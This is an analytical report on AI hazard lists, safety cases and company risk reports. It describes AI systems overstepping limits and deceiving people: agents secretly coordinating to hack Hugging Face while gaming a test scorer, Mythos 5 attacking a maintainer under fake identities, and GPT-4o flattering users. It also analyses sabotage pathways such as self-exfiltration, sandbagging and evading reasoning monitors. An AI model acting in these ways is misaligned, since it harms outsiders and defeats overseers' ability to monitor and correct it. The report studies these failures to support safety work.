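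Once the developer reads the letter, every proposal provides somewhere to record the hazard. The discovery-driven pattern gives the clearest next steps: find the cause, repair it and test the repair. A bespoke argument could also include the hazard, but its author would first have to decide where to put it. That might take a few hours or days, and a day's delay would put about three more people in hospital.

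### What each proposal can handle

All four proposals are fairly well suited to new routes to listed hazards. Enforced limits can block a route that nobody has thought of, and an indicator that measures the outcome can detect one. For instance, a developer that checks for poison instructions in a sample of everything its assistant writes may find the recipe in the corrected spreadsheet. An indicator that counts only blocked questions would miss it.

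New hazards are harder to capture. The discovery-driven pattern handles them well once they are discovered, but until then it protects people only where a limit happens to apply. A dynamic safety case can detect new hazards if some of its indicators are broad enough. Defeaters and the BIG argument can lead engineers to question the hazard list before release, which is the best time to find a hazard, but how well they work depends on what reviewers can imagine or learn from users.

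Only the BIG argument has a module that could cover new kinds of harm beyond injury and catastrophe. A countercase could also challenge the developer's definition of "safe", but whoever writes it would first have to notice what the definition leaves out. The discovery-driven pattern and dynamic safety cases rely on measurements, and developers rarely measure a harm that nobody has considered.

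## Case-specific risk reports and company safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks and risk reports, which roughly match the two sides of the dispute over patterns. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the catastrophic risks a company tracks and describes how the company will respond to them. A risk report is an argument about particular models, and the company can organise it around what it has learned about them.

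### How companies choose which risks to track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy sets thresholds in four areas: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research and development. It covers only the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so three deaths a year among heart patients would not qualify. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, although Anthropic blocks high-risk cyber tasks in Fable 5.

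Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Each risk report must cover at least the threats in the policy, so its writers can add another risk without waiting for an amendment. They must explain how they identify risks, but the policy does not prescribe a search for new ones.

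Anthropic has become more flexible about evidence and safeguards. In 2024 it stopped using tests specified in advance, partly because such tests "may miss emerging risks". It later dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it considered them "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. This leaves the list of risks as the most fixed part of its policy.

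*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that 12 companies had published by 2025. Nine tracked between two and four areas of risk. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover all four that the researchers looked for: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and automated machine learning research. But its framework relied on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which makes it hard to predict what would lead the company to add another area.

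OpenAI and Meta published tests for adding a risk to their lists. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (roughly, beyond what people could already do without the model), and either instantaneous or irremediable. A company needs a filter because it cannot track every conceivable harm, but this one makes unfamiliar hazards harder to list. Nobody can measure a kind of harm that has not been defined, so the risk from the job references that all read alike would probably not have counted as measurable.

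Cohere's reasoning was even less favourable to new hazards, because a hazard that nobody has studied could not meet its standard of evidence. The company excluded radiological and nuclear risks and risks from autonomous models because studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

### Ratings of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company commits to a process for finding risks it has not yet identified, such as open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for problems without a list of targets.

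All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on this criterion. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject, and 10% means that it barely does. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a deliberate search for new categories of risk.

This result has little effect on the total scores, because the criterion on unknown risks is only one part of risk identification, which counts for a quarter of the total. Risk identification also includes criteria on known risks and on modelling how risks lead to harm.

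| Company | Total score | Risk identification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Cohere (lowest total) | 8% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% |

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score three times the median total. It would still score no more than 10% on unknown risks, because no other company has a strong written commitment on them.

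Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' published frameworks, so their ratings can miss work that a company did but left out of its framework. For example, they did not count the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic described in 2022. The ratings can also credit a company for commitments it does not keep. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. The ratings predate Anthropic's current policy, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

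Companies may have a legal reason to promise less in their frameworks than they do in practice. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to search for unknown risks could face a penalty that a company with a short, fixed list of risks would avoid.

### The EU's code of practice

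The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a fixed list of risks with an open search for others. Developers of models that pose systemic risks can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also compile a list of other risks their model could pose on a systemic scale. The code directs them to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and to use information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses. These five categories work like the prompts in STPA. A developer might think of the job references under "society as a whole" and the heart patients under "public health", but would still have to decide whether either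 harm was large enough to be systemic.

This is better than a fixed list alone because a developer that assessed only the four named risks would not have met its obligation. But the duty does not specify how thoroughly a developer must search for other risks. A signatory could hold one short workshop, find none and honestly report that result, even though it would be nearly worthless.

Signatories submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the office might hold unpublished evidence of a careful search. Stelling and colleagues also did not score the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025.

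### A report about one model

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give a detailed example of a bespoke argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, their October report on Claude Opus 4. They explain that they called it a "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, whereas "safety case" might have implied that they had achieved a level set in advance.

Anthropic's (2025) report is about sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic began by claiming that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide evidence of its actions during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

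The authors then examined nine pathways to catastrophe. For each, they estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its hardest action would be. They also rated the factors that reduced the risk as strong, moderate or weak. Four of the pathways show how the reasoning varied:

| Pathway | Frequency needed | Complexity needed | Main reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing deliberately poor work across safety research | High | Low | The model probably lacks the motive (strong) |
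| Copying itself to an outside server and operating there | Low | High | Staff would probably detect it (strong) |
| Distorting decisions in a major government | High | Moderate | The model probably lacks the motive, and governments restrict its use (both strong) |
| Leaking the developer's confidential information | Low | Low | The model probably lacks the motive (moderate) |

Anthropic aimed to show that the same evidence would largely deal with any severe sabotage pathway, not that its list of pathways was complete. It called this a "narrower claim", but in one sense the claim is broader, because it also covers pathways that nobody listed. It works like an inability argument. The evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable and bad at concealment would apply to any unlisted pathway that required a long series of difficult steps, and the evidence that the model had no persistent dangerous goals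 would apply to any that required thousands of small acts of sabotage.

The argument is weakest for an unlisted pathway that requires only one simple action. Suppose a model changed a single figure in a memo that a minister read before an urgent decision. The three claims would provide little reassurance, because the model would not need great skill or a lasting goal. Anthropic therefore considered leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm.

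The report includes hazards that the 2024 cyber template does not cover, such as sabotage of safety research and tampering with the data used to train later models. But researchers already knew about the general danger, and the 2024 sketches for ASL-4 models had addressed sabotage, so the report mostly describes new ways a known hazard could arise.

Case-specific testing did add something that a general list could not have supplied. Opus 4 almost never tried to copy itself out of Anthropic's systems, but in tests where the copying had already happened, it did not seem to object to operating without authorisation. Its reluctance to copy itself was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave afterwards.

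The report still excluded sycophancy, as well as harm that people intentionally cause with the model. Anthropic could have studied Opus 4 for another year without considering the heart patients, because it had ruled out that kind of hazard at the start.

### What the reviewers objected to

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the pilot report using internal material and interviews with Anthropic's staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

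METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that the model does not write down. Anthropic had relied on Opus 4's written reasoning to reveal bad intentions during complex tasks. METR thought that the model might pursue a misaligned goal more instinctively, without writing it out, and that Anthropic could therefore be overconfident about both the model's motives and its own monitoring. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4.

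METR also objected to individual inferences. Anthropic had cited how easily malicious prompts tricked Opus 4 as a sign that its abilities were limited, but METR pointed out that a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would not benefit from pretending to be unreliable, because people would then give it less to do. METR replied that a model might benefit from hiding its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

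METR accepted that the nine pathways were enough to support the overall conclusion. Its agreement is useful evidence, but would be stronger if METR had drawn up its own list before reading Anthropic's. Experts in the same small field may also overlook the same things.

METR used some fixed structure even when reviewing Anthropic's bespoke report. Near the start, it asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", similar to one from its GPT-5 evaluation, to confirm assumptions that METR expected to matter. The checklist let METR ask about facts that Anthropic might not have thought to mention.

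Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with reviewers also led them to "substantially revise our threat models" and to change how Anthropic trains models. This is good evidence that the exercise improved the analysis, but they do not separate the effect of writing a bespoke argument from the effect of scrutiny by determined reviewers, who could also have examined a completed template.

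### How the reports changed

Anthropic later promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. As Anthropic (2026) explains, it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, and the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

The structure of Anthropic's risk reports changed each time. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 begins with expectations based on earlier models, then turns to the alignment tests and whether the model could have undermined them. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has a long section on monitoring the training process. In the pilot, "Claim 1" was that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, but by August 2026 it was that models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

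Rewriting the argument was sensible because the old claims were going out of date. A template based on the pilot would have encouraged engineers to keep arguing that their models were unreliable.

Anthropic also changed how it dealt with completeness. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims in its misalignment argument. Four of the other claims deal at least partly with misalignment that the company has not detected. So Anthropic added something close to the completeness premise, which the pilot had avoided, to an argument it was writing for itself. The report has about two pages on this premise and about nine on covert capabilities. Page counts are a poor measure of quality, but the cyber template had a similar imbalance.

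The newer reports cover more than sabotage. In February 2026, Anthropic published the first risk report under its rewritten policy, covering "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that one of the report's arguments missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also contribute to the danger. Anthropic had already listed automated research as a hazard, so METR had found an overlooked route to it.

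Anthropic's policy directs outside reviewers to consider whether a report has enough information to assess "the identified risks", whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree with it, and how to reduce those risks. It does not explicitly direct them to name risks the report missed. The policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version omits important information.

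The policy requires each risk report to describe important departures from the safeguards in the previous one, and this fixed requirement probably helped reveal another gap. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the August report disclosed an 11-month gap in the bioweapon filters and downgraded the company's February verdict. Biological weapons had been on the list throughout that period.

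### Greenblatt's argument for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that developers should focus on risk reports rather than safety cases. He doubts that companies could make strong safety cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years, or that they would slow down by themselves if they failed to. In that situation, the public would learn more from an honest account of the danger than from an unconvincing argument that AI was safe.

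He also worries that writing a safety case makes researchers look for reasons why a model is safe, which is close to Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. Because people disagree so much about the risks of AI, he thinks gathering evidence is more useful than arguing for one conclusion. Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 paper set out the four types of safety argument, has also come to prefer risk reports for the near term. He thinks safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development too much to be politically viable.

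Evidence is hard to check without a stated argument. If a company published 200 test results and concluded that the risk was low, a reviewer could confirm every result without knowing which ones the conclusion depended on. METR had a mild version of this problem even with the pilot. It wanted Anthropic to make clearer which results would have changed the conclusion if they had been different.

This reply counts against treating a risk report as a collection of findings, but it does not defeat Greenblatt's proposal, because a risk report can contain an explicit argument, as Anthropic's do. Dropping the word "safe" is not enough to avoid the completeness premise. A report that only describes the risks found does not need the premise, but a conclusion that the total risk is "very low", which Anthropic reached for sabotage, is also a claim about the pathways that were not found.

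Giving up a standard set in advance also has a drawback. A regulator can reject a safety case that fails to establish the required level of safety, but a company that accurately reports a high risk may still be free to continue. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate.

### Comparing the two approaches

Fixed lists give broader but shallower coverage than case-specific reports. Under a framework, a company assesses every model for the same few risks, so it is less likely to overlook one, such as biological weapons. The pilot report covered only sabotage, but it included distinctions and test results that would not fit in a general policy. Neither kind of document would have covered the harms to heart patients or job applicants, because both were about catastrophes.

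Bespoke reports take much more work. The pilot went through several rounds of revision with two teams of reviewers. It covered Opus 4.1, but Anthropic had released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, by the time it published the report, and the report did not cover them. Anthropic had listed the conditions under which a later model could rely on the same argument, and the events that would invalidate the argument, such as a new alignment test with worrying results. Kelly and McDermid wanted this kind of documentation for patterns. Here it made part of a bespoke report reusable. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and can analyse similar models together.

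In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones. A company that had to write a full case-specific report for every release might similarly cut back on searching for unfamiliar hazards, since that work has no obvious end point.

Fixed structures make companies easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues could score 12 frameworks on the same criteria. Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable report from another developer when the pilot came out, and even Anthropic's own reports are hard to compare because their claims keep changing. An outside assessor can provide the common structure instead. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But if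 every company used the same list, they could all miss the same hazard.

Company frameworks and case-specific reports both depend on people to think of new hazards. The people who write a framework do most of this when they choose its categories, and later staff may treat that work as finished. Writers of a case-specific report get a new chance to think of hazards each time, but they may not come up with any new ones. METR's objection about automated research suggests that involving a second group of people helps more than starting a report from scratch.

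Companies could learn more from those reviewers, with little extra work, if each reviewer listed threats before seeing the company's list and then published how far the two lists overlap. A small overlap would be clear evidence that the company's list was incomplete, whether its argument was written for the specific case or followed a pattern.

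## Incidents with general-purpose models that test hazard lists made in advance

Incidents can also be used to check a company's hazard list, much as hospital records were used to identify medication errors that two FMEA teams had left out. Three incidents are documented well enough for this check: an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and two cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which AI agents attacked outsiders. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.

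### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is close to the hazard that killed the invented heart patients. OpenAI has not reported how many people, if any, the update harmed.

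OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of such an incident. The model update it describes combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

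Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, asked experienced staff to talk to it, and tried it on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, it checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

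Yet OpenAI's staff had discussed the hazard for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not included sycophancy in the criteria it used to decide whether to release a model.

Some expert testers did feel that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it. Their approval was poor evidence, since people often like flattery. Suppose an update had a 70% chance of good ratings if it was not sycophantic and a 90% chance if it was. The measure of evidence from *Assurance 2.0* would then give:

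(0.7 − 0.9) / (0.7 + 0.9) = −0.125.

On these invented figures, good ratings should have made OpenAI slightly *less* confident that the update was free of sycophancy. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have had the same problem.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch.

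OpenAI also noticed that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. An engineer who rated sycophancy a minor hazard in early 2024 might have been right at the time, but this change in use would have made the rating out of date even if nobody had changed the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had set up a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to use.

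The agents were trying to pass their tests, many of which were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer but believed an automated scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

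OpenAI listed cyberattacks as a risk, but its published checks were about the harm a released model could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A safety case written for a release decision would not have covered those agents. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying afterwards that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

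People nearly discovered the problem several times. The first message appeared on 12 May, during training. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a later outage did not know about the board or grasp its importance. In early July they rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing, which accidentally erased the board, and then restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. An ordinary security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

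OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may slightly overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this sort of behaviour.

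### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident in its own cybersecurity tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran 122 tests with seven models, asking agents to find protected data inside a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

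Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model acted outside the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

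AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Ariane 5's engineers had also kept a judgement that was sound for an earlier system. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. As at OpenAI, general security monitoring caught the problem, in this case by detecting unusual network traffic.

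The Anthropic policy that took effect that month covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, so the hazard was on the company's list in very general terms. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low, though it lists the possibility of underestimating this among the report's limitations. Behaviour like Mythos 5's fits sensibly under that claim, but Anthropic published the report after the incident, so the claim is not evidence of foresight.

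AISI's researchers later replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They restarted the task just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 runs that included all 16. When the researchers instead asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to three in 25 runs.

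A developer might support a claim that a model is trustworthy by asking it thousands of questions about right and wrong. This result weakens that kind of evidence, because Mythos 5 could have answered this question correctly and still attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in most of the other models they tested, though its size depended on the exact question.

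### Where a pattern would have put them

A standard pattern could have accommodated all three hazards.

| Incident | On a list beforehand? | Degree of novelty | Claim that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattery | In the Model Spec, but not among the release tests | New hazard | Interactions are not hazardous |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Cyberattacks were, as something a release might enable | New hazard | The agents are independent and do not interact |
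| Mythos 5's attack | Misalignment was, in general terms | New route | The system is safe in context C under control K |

The entries in the middle columns depend on how the hazard lists are worded. If OpenAI's list had included "a model takes harmful action that nobody requested", the break-in would have counted as a new route. I would therefore not rely much on the difference between the second and third rows.

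The first two claims come from Kelly and McDermid's functional breakdown pattern, which was designed for conventional machinery but works better here than one might expect. For GPT-4o, an engineer could have treated each change in the update as a function and asked whether the combination was hazardous. OpenAI examined the changes separately and also tested the combined model, but it did not measure the behavior that went wrong.

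The pattern also lets an engineer argue that there are no interactions, and the break-in shows how that argument can fail. The 1,200 agents formed 719,400 pairs, too many to examine one by one, and OpenAI relied on keeping the agents apart with barriers it had tested. An engineer could have cited those tests as evidence that the agents were independent, and a reviewer might well have accepted the claim. It would still have been false, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the barriers.

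The pattern might have helped more in late May. If a safety case had included the claim that the agents could not communicate, a single message between two of them would have disproved it. The team that saw the message board could then have reported a specific claim as false, which would have given the leaders a reason to keep the tests stopped. That assumes they kept the safety case up to date and read it, which the Nimrod project team did not do.

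None of the patterns would have helped much with the safety of the testing itself, which was the dangerous activity in both July incidents. Neither the ALARP pattern nor the 2024 cyber template includes a claim that the tests a developer cites as evidence are safe to run. A template could add one. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) provides a good basis for it, concluding that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Such a claim would cover conduct that nobody had predicted, provided the test environment's barriers held.

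The break-in also weakens inability arguments, which depend on the model's capability, *a*. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. If agents can combine their efforts, *a* must represent the capability of the largest group that might form, which a developer does not measure by testing one agent at a time.

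### Teams that are less safe than their members

Agents can also create a hazard by cooperating as their developer intended. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. They tested five Anthropic models on two programming projects and ten consulting proposals. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be fully achieved.

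In one of the programming projects, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at $1,000 or less. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis.

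The conflict is easy to verify. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that met the budget could treat at most 14 of the 100 patients, and so would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and assigned them to eight programmers, who could not contact each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught a 59 percentage point smaller share of cases than a single agent's programs did, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

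Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for bystanders each leaving it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried some obvious remedies that did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A developer could easily list peer review as a safeguard in a safety case, and someone assessing the case would probably find it reasonable. On the sepsis task, the best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one agent was responsible for meeting it, with permission to change anyone's work.

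The size of the gap is specific to these tasks. The goals conflicted by design, so the experiment measured which goal the agents favoured, not how often teams cause harm in real products. A team that treats fewer patients, for example, also does better on the business goal. The gap also did not grow steadily with capability across tasks, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. That unpredictability is more troubling for a safety case than the size of the gap, because a developer can't test a single agent and then apply a standard correction for teams.

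A safety case about one model at a time has no natural place for this hazard. Its claims could all be true of each agent, and the team could still produce a dangerous program because of how the manager divided the work. Concluding that the team is safe because each agent is safe would be the fallacy of composition that Greenwell and colleagues found in an air traffic argument. An engineer could include the hazard in the system module of the BIG argument, or in the functional breakdown pattern by counting each agent as a function. The customer who assembles the team would often have to write that part, and might not know that the problem exists.

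The agents in the sepsis teams stuck to their own tasks and left the group's problems alone, which is nearly the opposite of what happened in the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's agents dropped their own tasks to serve the group's aims. OpenAI is now training its models to stay within their original task and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This is a sensible response to the break-in, but it could make diffusion of responsibility worse. A developer would notice this only if it checked its safety measures for new hazards, as Feakins and colleagues recommend.

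### Hazards that tests did catch

Lists made in advance have had successes too. In the case of cyber capability, tests detected a listed hazard and the developer restricted access. The 2024 cyber template and most company frameworks had listed cyber capability as a danger, and AISI had practice networks ready to measure it. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in six of 10 attempts, and another, which no model had completed before, in three of 10. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's safety filters, by invitation only.

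A second success came from adding a hazard to the list after an incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI ran simulations to test the model for the kind of conduct AISI had seen from Mythos 5. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In Järviniemi and colleagues' comparison of eight models across 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%.

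However, naming the hazard did not establish how dangerous Astra was. Astra did far better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test for break-ins, but worse in AISI's, at 32% against 7%. The tests used different situations, and in 89% of AISI's runs, Astra's reasoning included statements that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Astra might behave better or worse when its reasoning treats the situation as real.

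The newest Anthropic models almost never attacked in these simulations, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, a developer could mark the hazard on its list as resolved when it still exists.

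The clearest success involved a capability, which a model can show when asked, while all three incidents involved conduct that nobody had asked for. Testers can measure a capability by setting a task, but to find unwanted conduct they must first create a situation that brings it out. This may be why lists of capabilities have worked better, although three incidents are too few to establish it.

### How much the incidents prove

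These incidents look more predictable in hindsight than they were. Just two weeks before AISI disclosed its incident, OpenAI had revealed what CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called "the first publicly known incident" of models escaping a test environment and hacking another company. "It happened again," Willison (2026) wrote a day after AISI's disclosure, but AISI had not anticipated conduct of this extent and severity.

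Documents from before an incident are a better guide to what people could have foreseen. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues had already called for research on systems that act by themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 classification of multi-agent failures that includes collusion. So a diligent engineer could have found the general idea behind the break-in by reading published work. But researchers have warned of many hazards, and to judge how useful those warnings were, one would also have to count the ones that never came true.

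The selection of incidents is also a problem. These three are available because somebody noticed them, which can take a long time. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of records containing a fourth case, from January. The company found that case only in August, while gathering material for METR.

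Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found the same four cases, with no others as serious. The capture-recapture formula gives a reassuring estimate:

(3 × 4) / 3 = 4 cases in total.

But both searches relied on AI to recognise misconduct, so they could have missed the same things. Neither would have found a harm that left no sign in any single record, such as job references that all read alike. People also have to recognise something as harmful before they call it an incident. These limits may be why none of the three incidents involved a new kind of harm.

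The published accounts have limits. OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of the sycophancy episode. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate the break-in, and OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions they could investigate. They could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. They found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

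Finally, a hazard can be missing from a public list even though people inside the organisation know about it. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and one of its teams had seen the message board about six weeks before the attack. AISI had considered the risk of leaving the internet connected. In each case somebody knew part of the problem, but this did not change the decision in time. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence that nobody can list such hazards in advance. They more strongly support the explanation from the Nimrod case, where engineers had recorded a hazard without properly assessing it. A bespoke argument would have had an advantage only if its author had talked to the testers who thought GPT-4o seemed off, or to the team that saw the message board.
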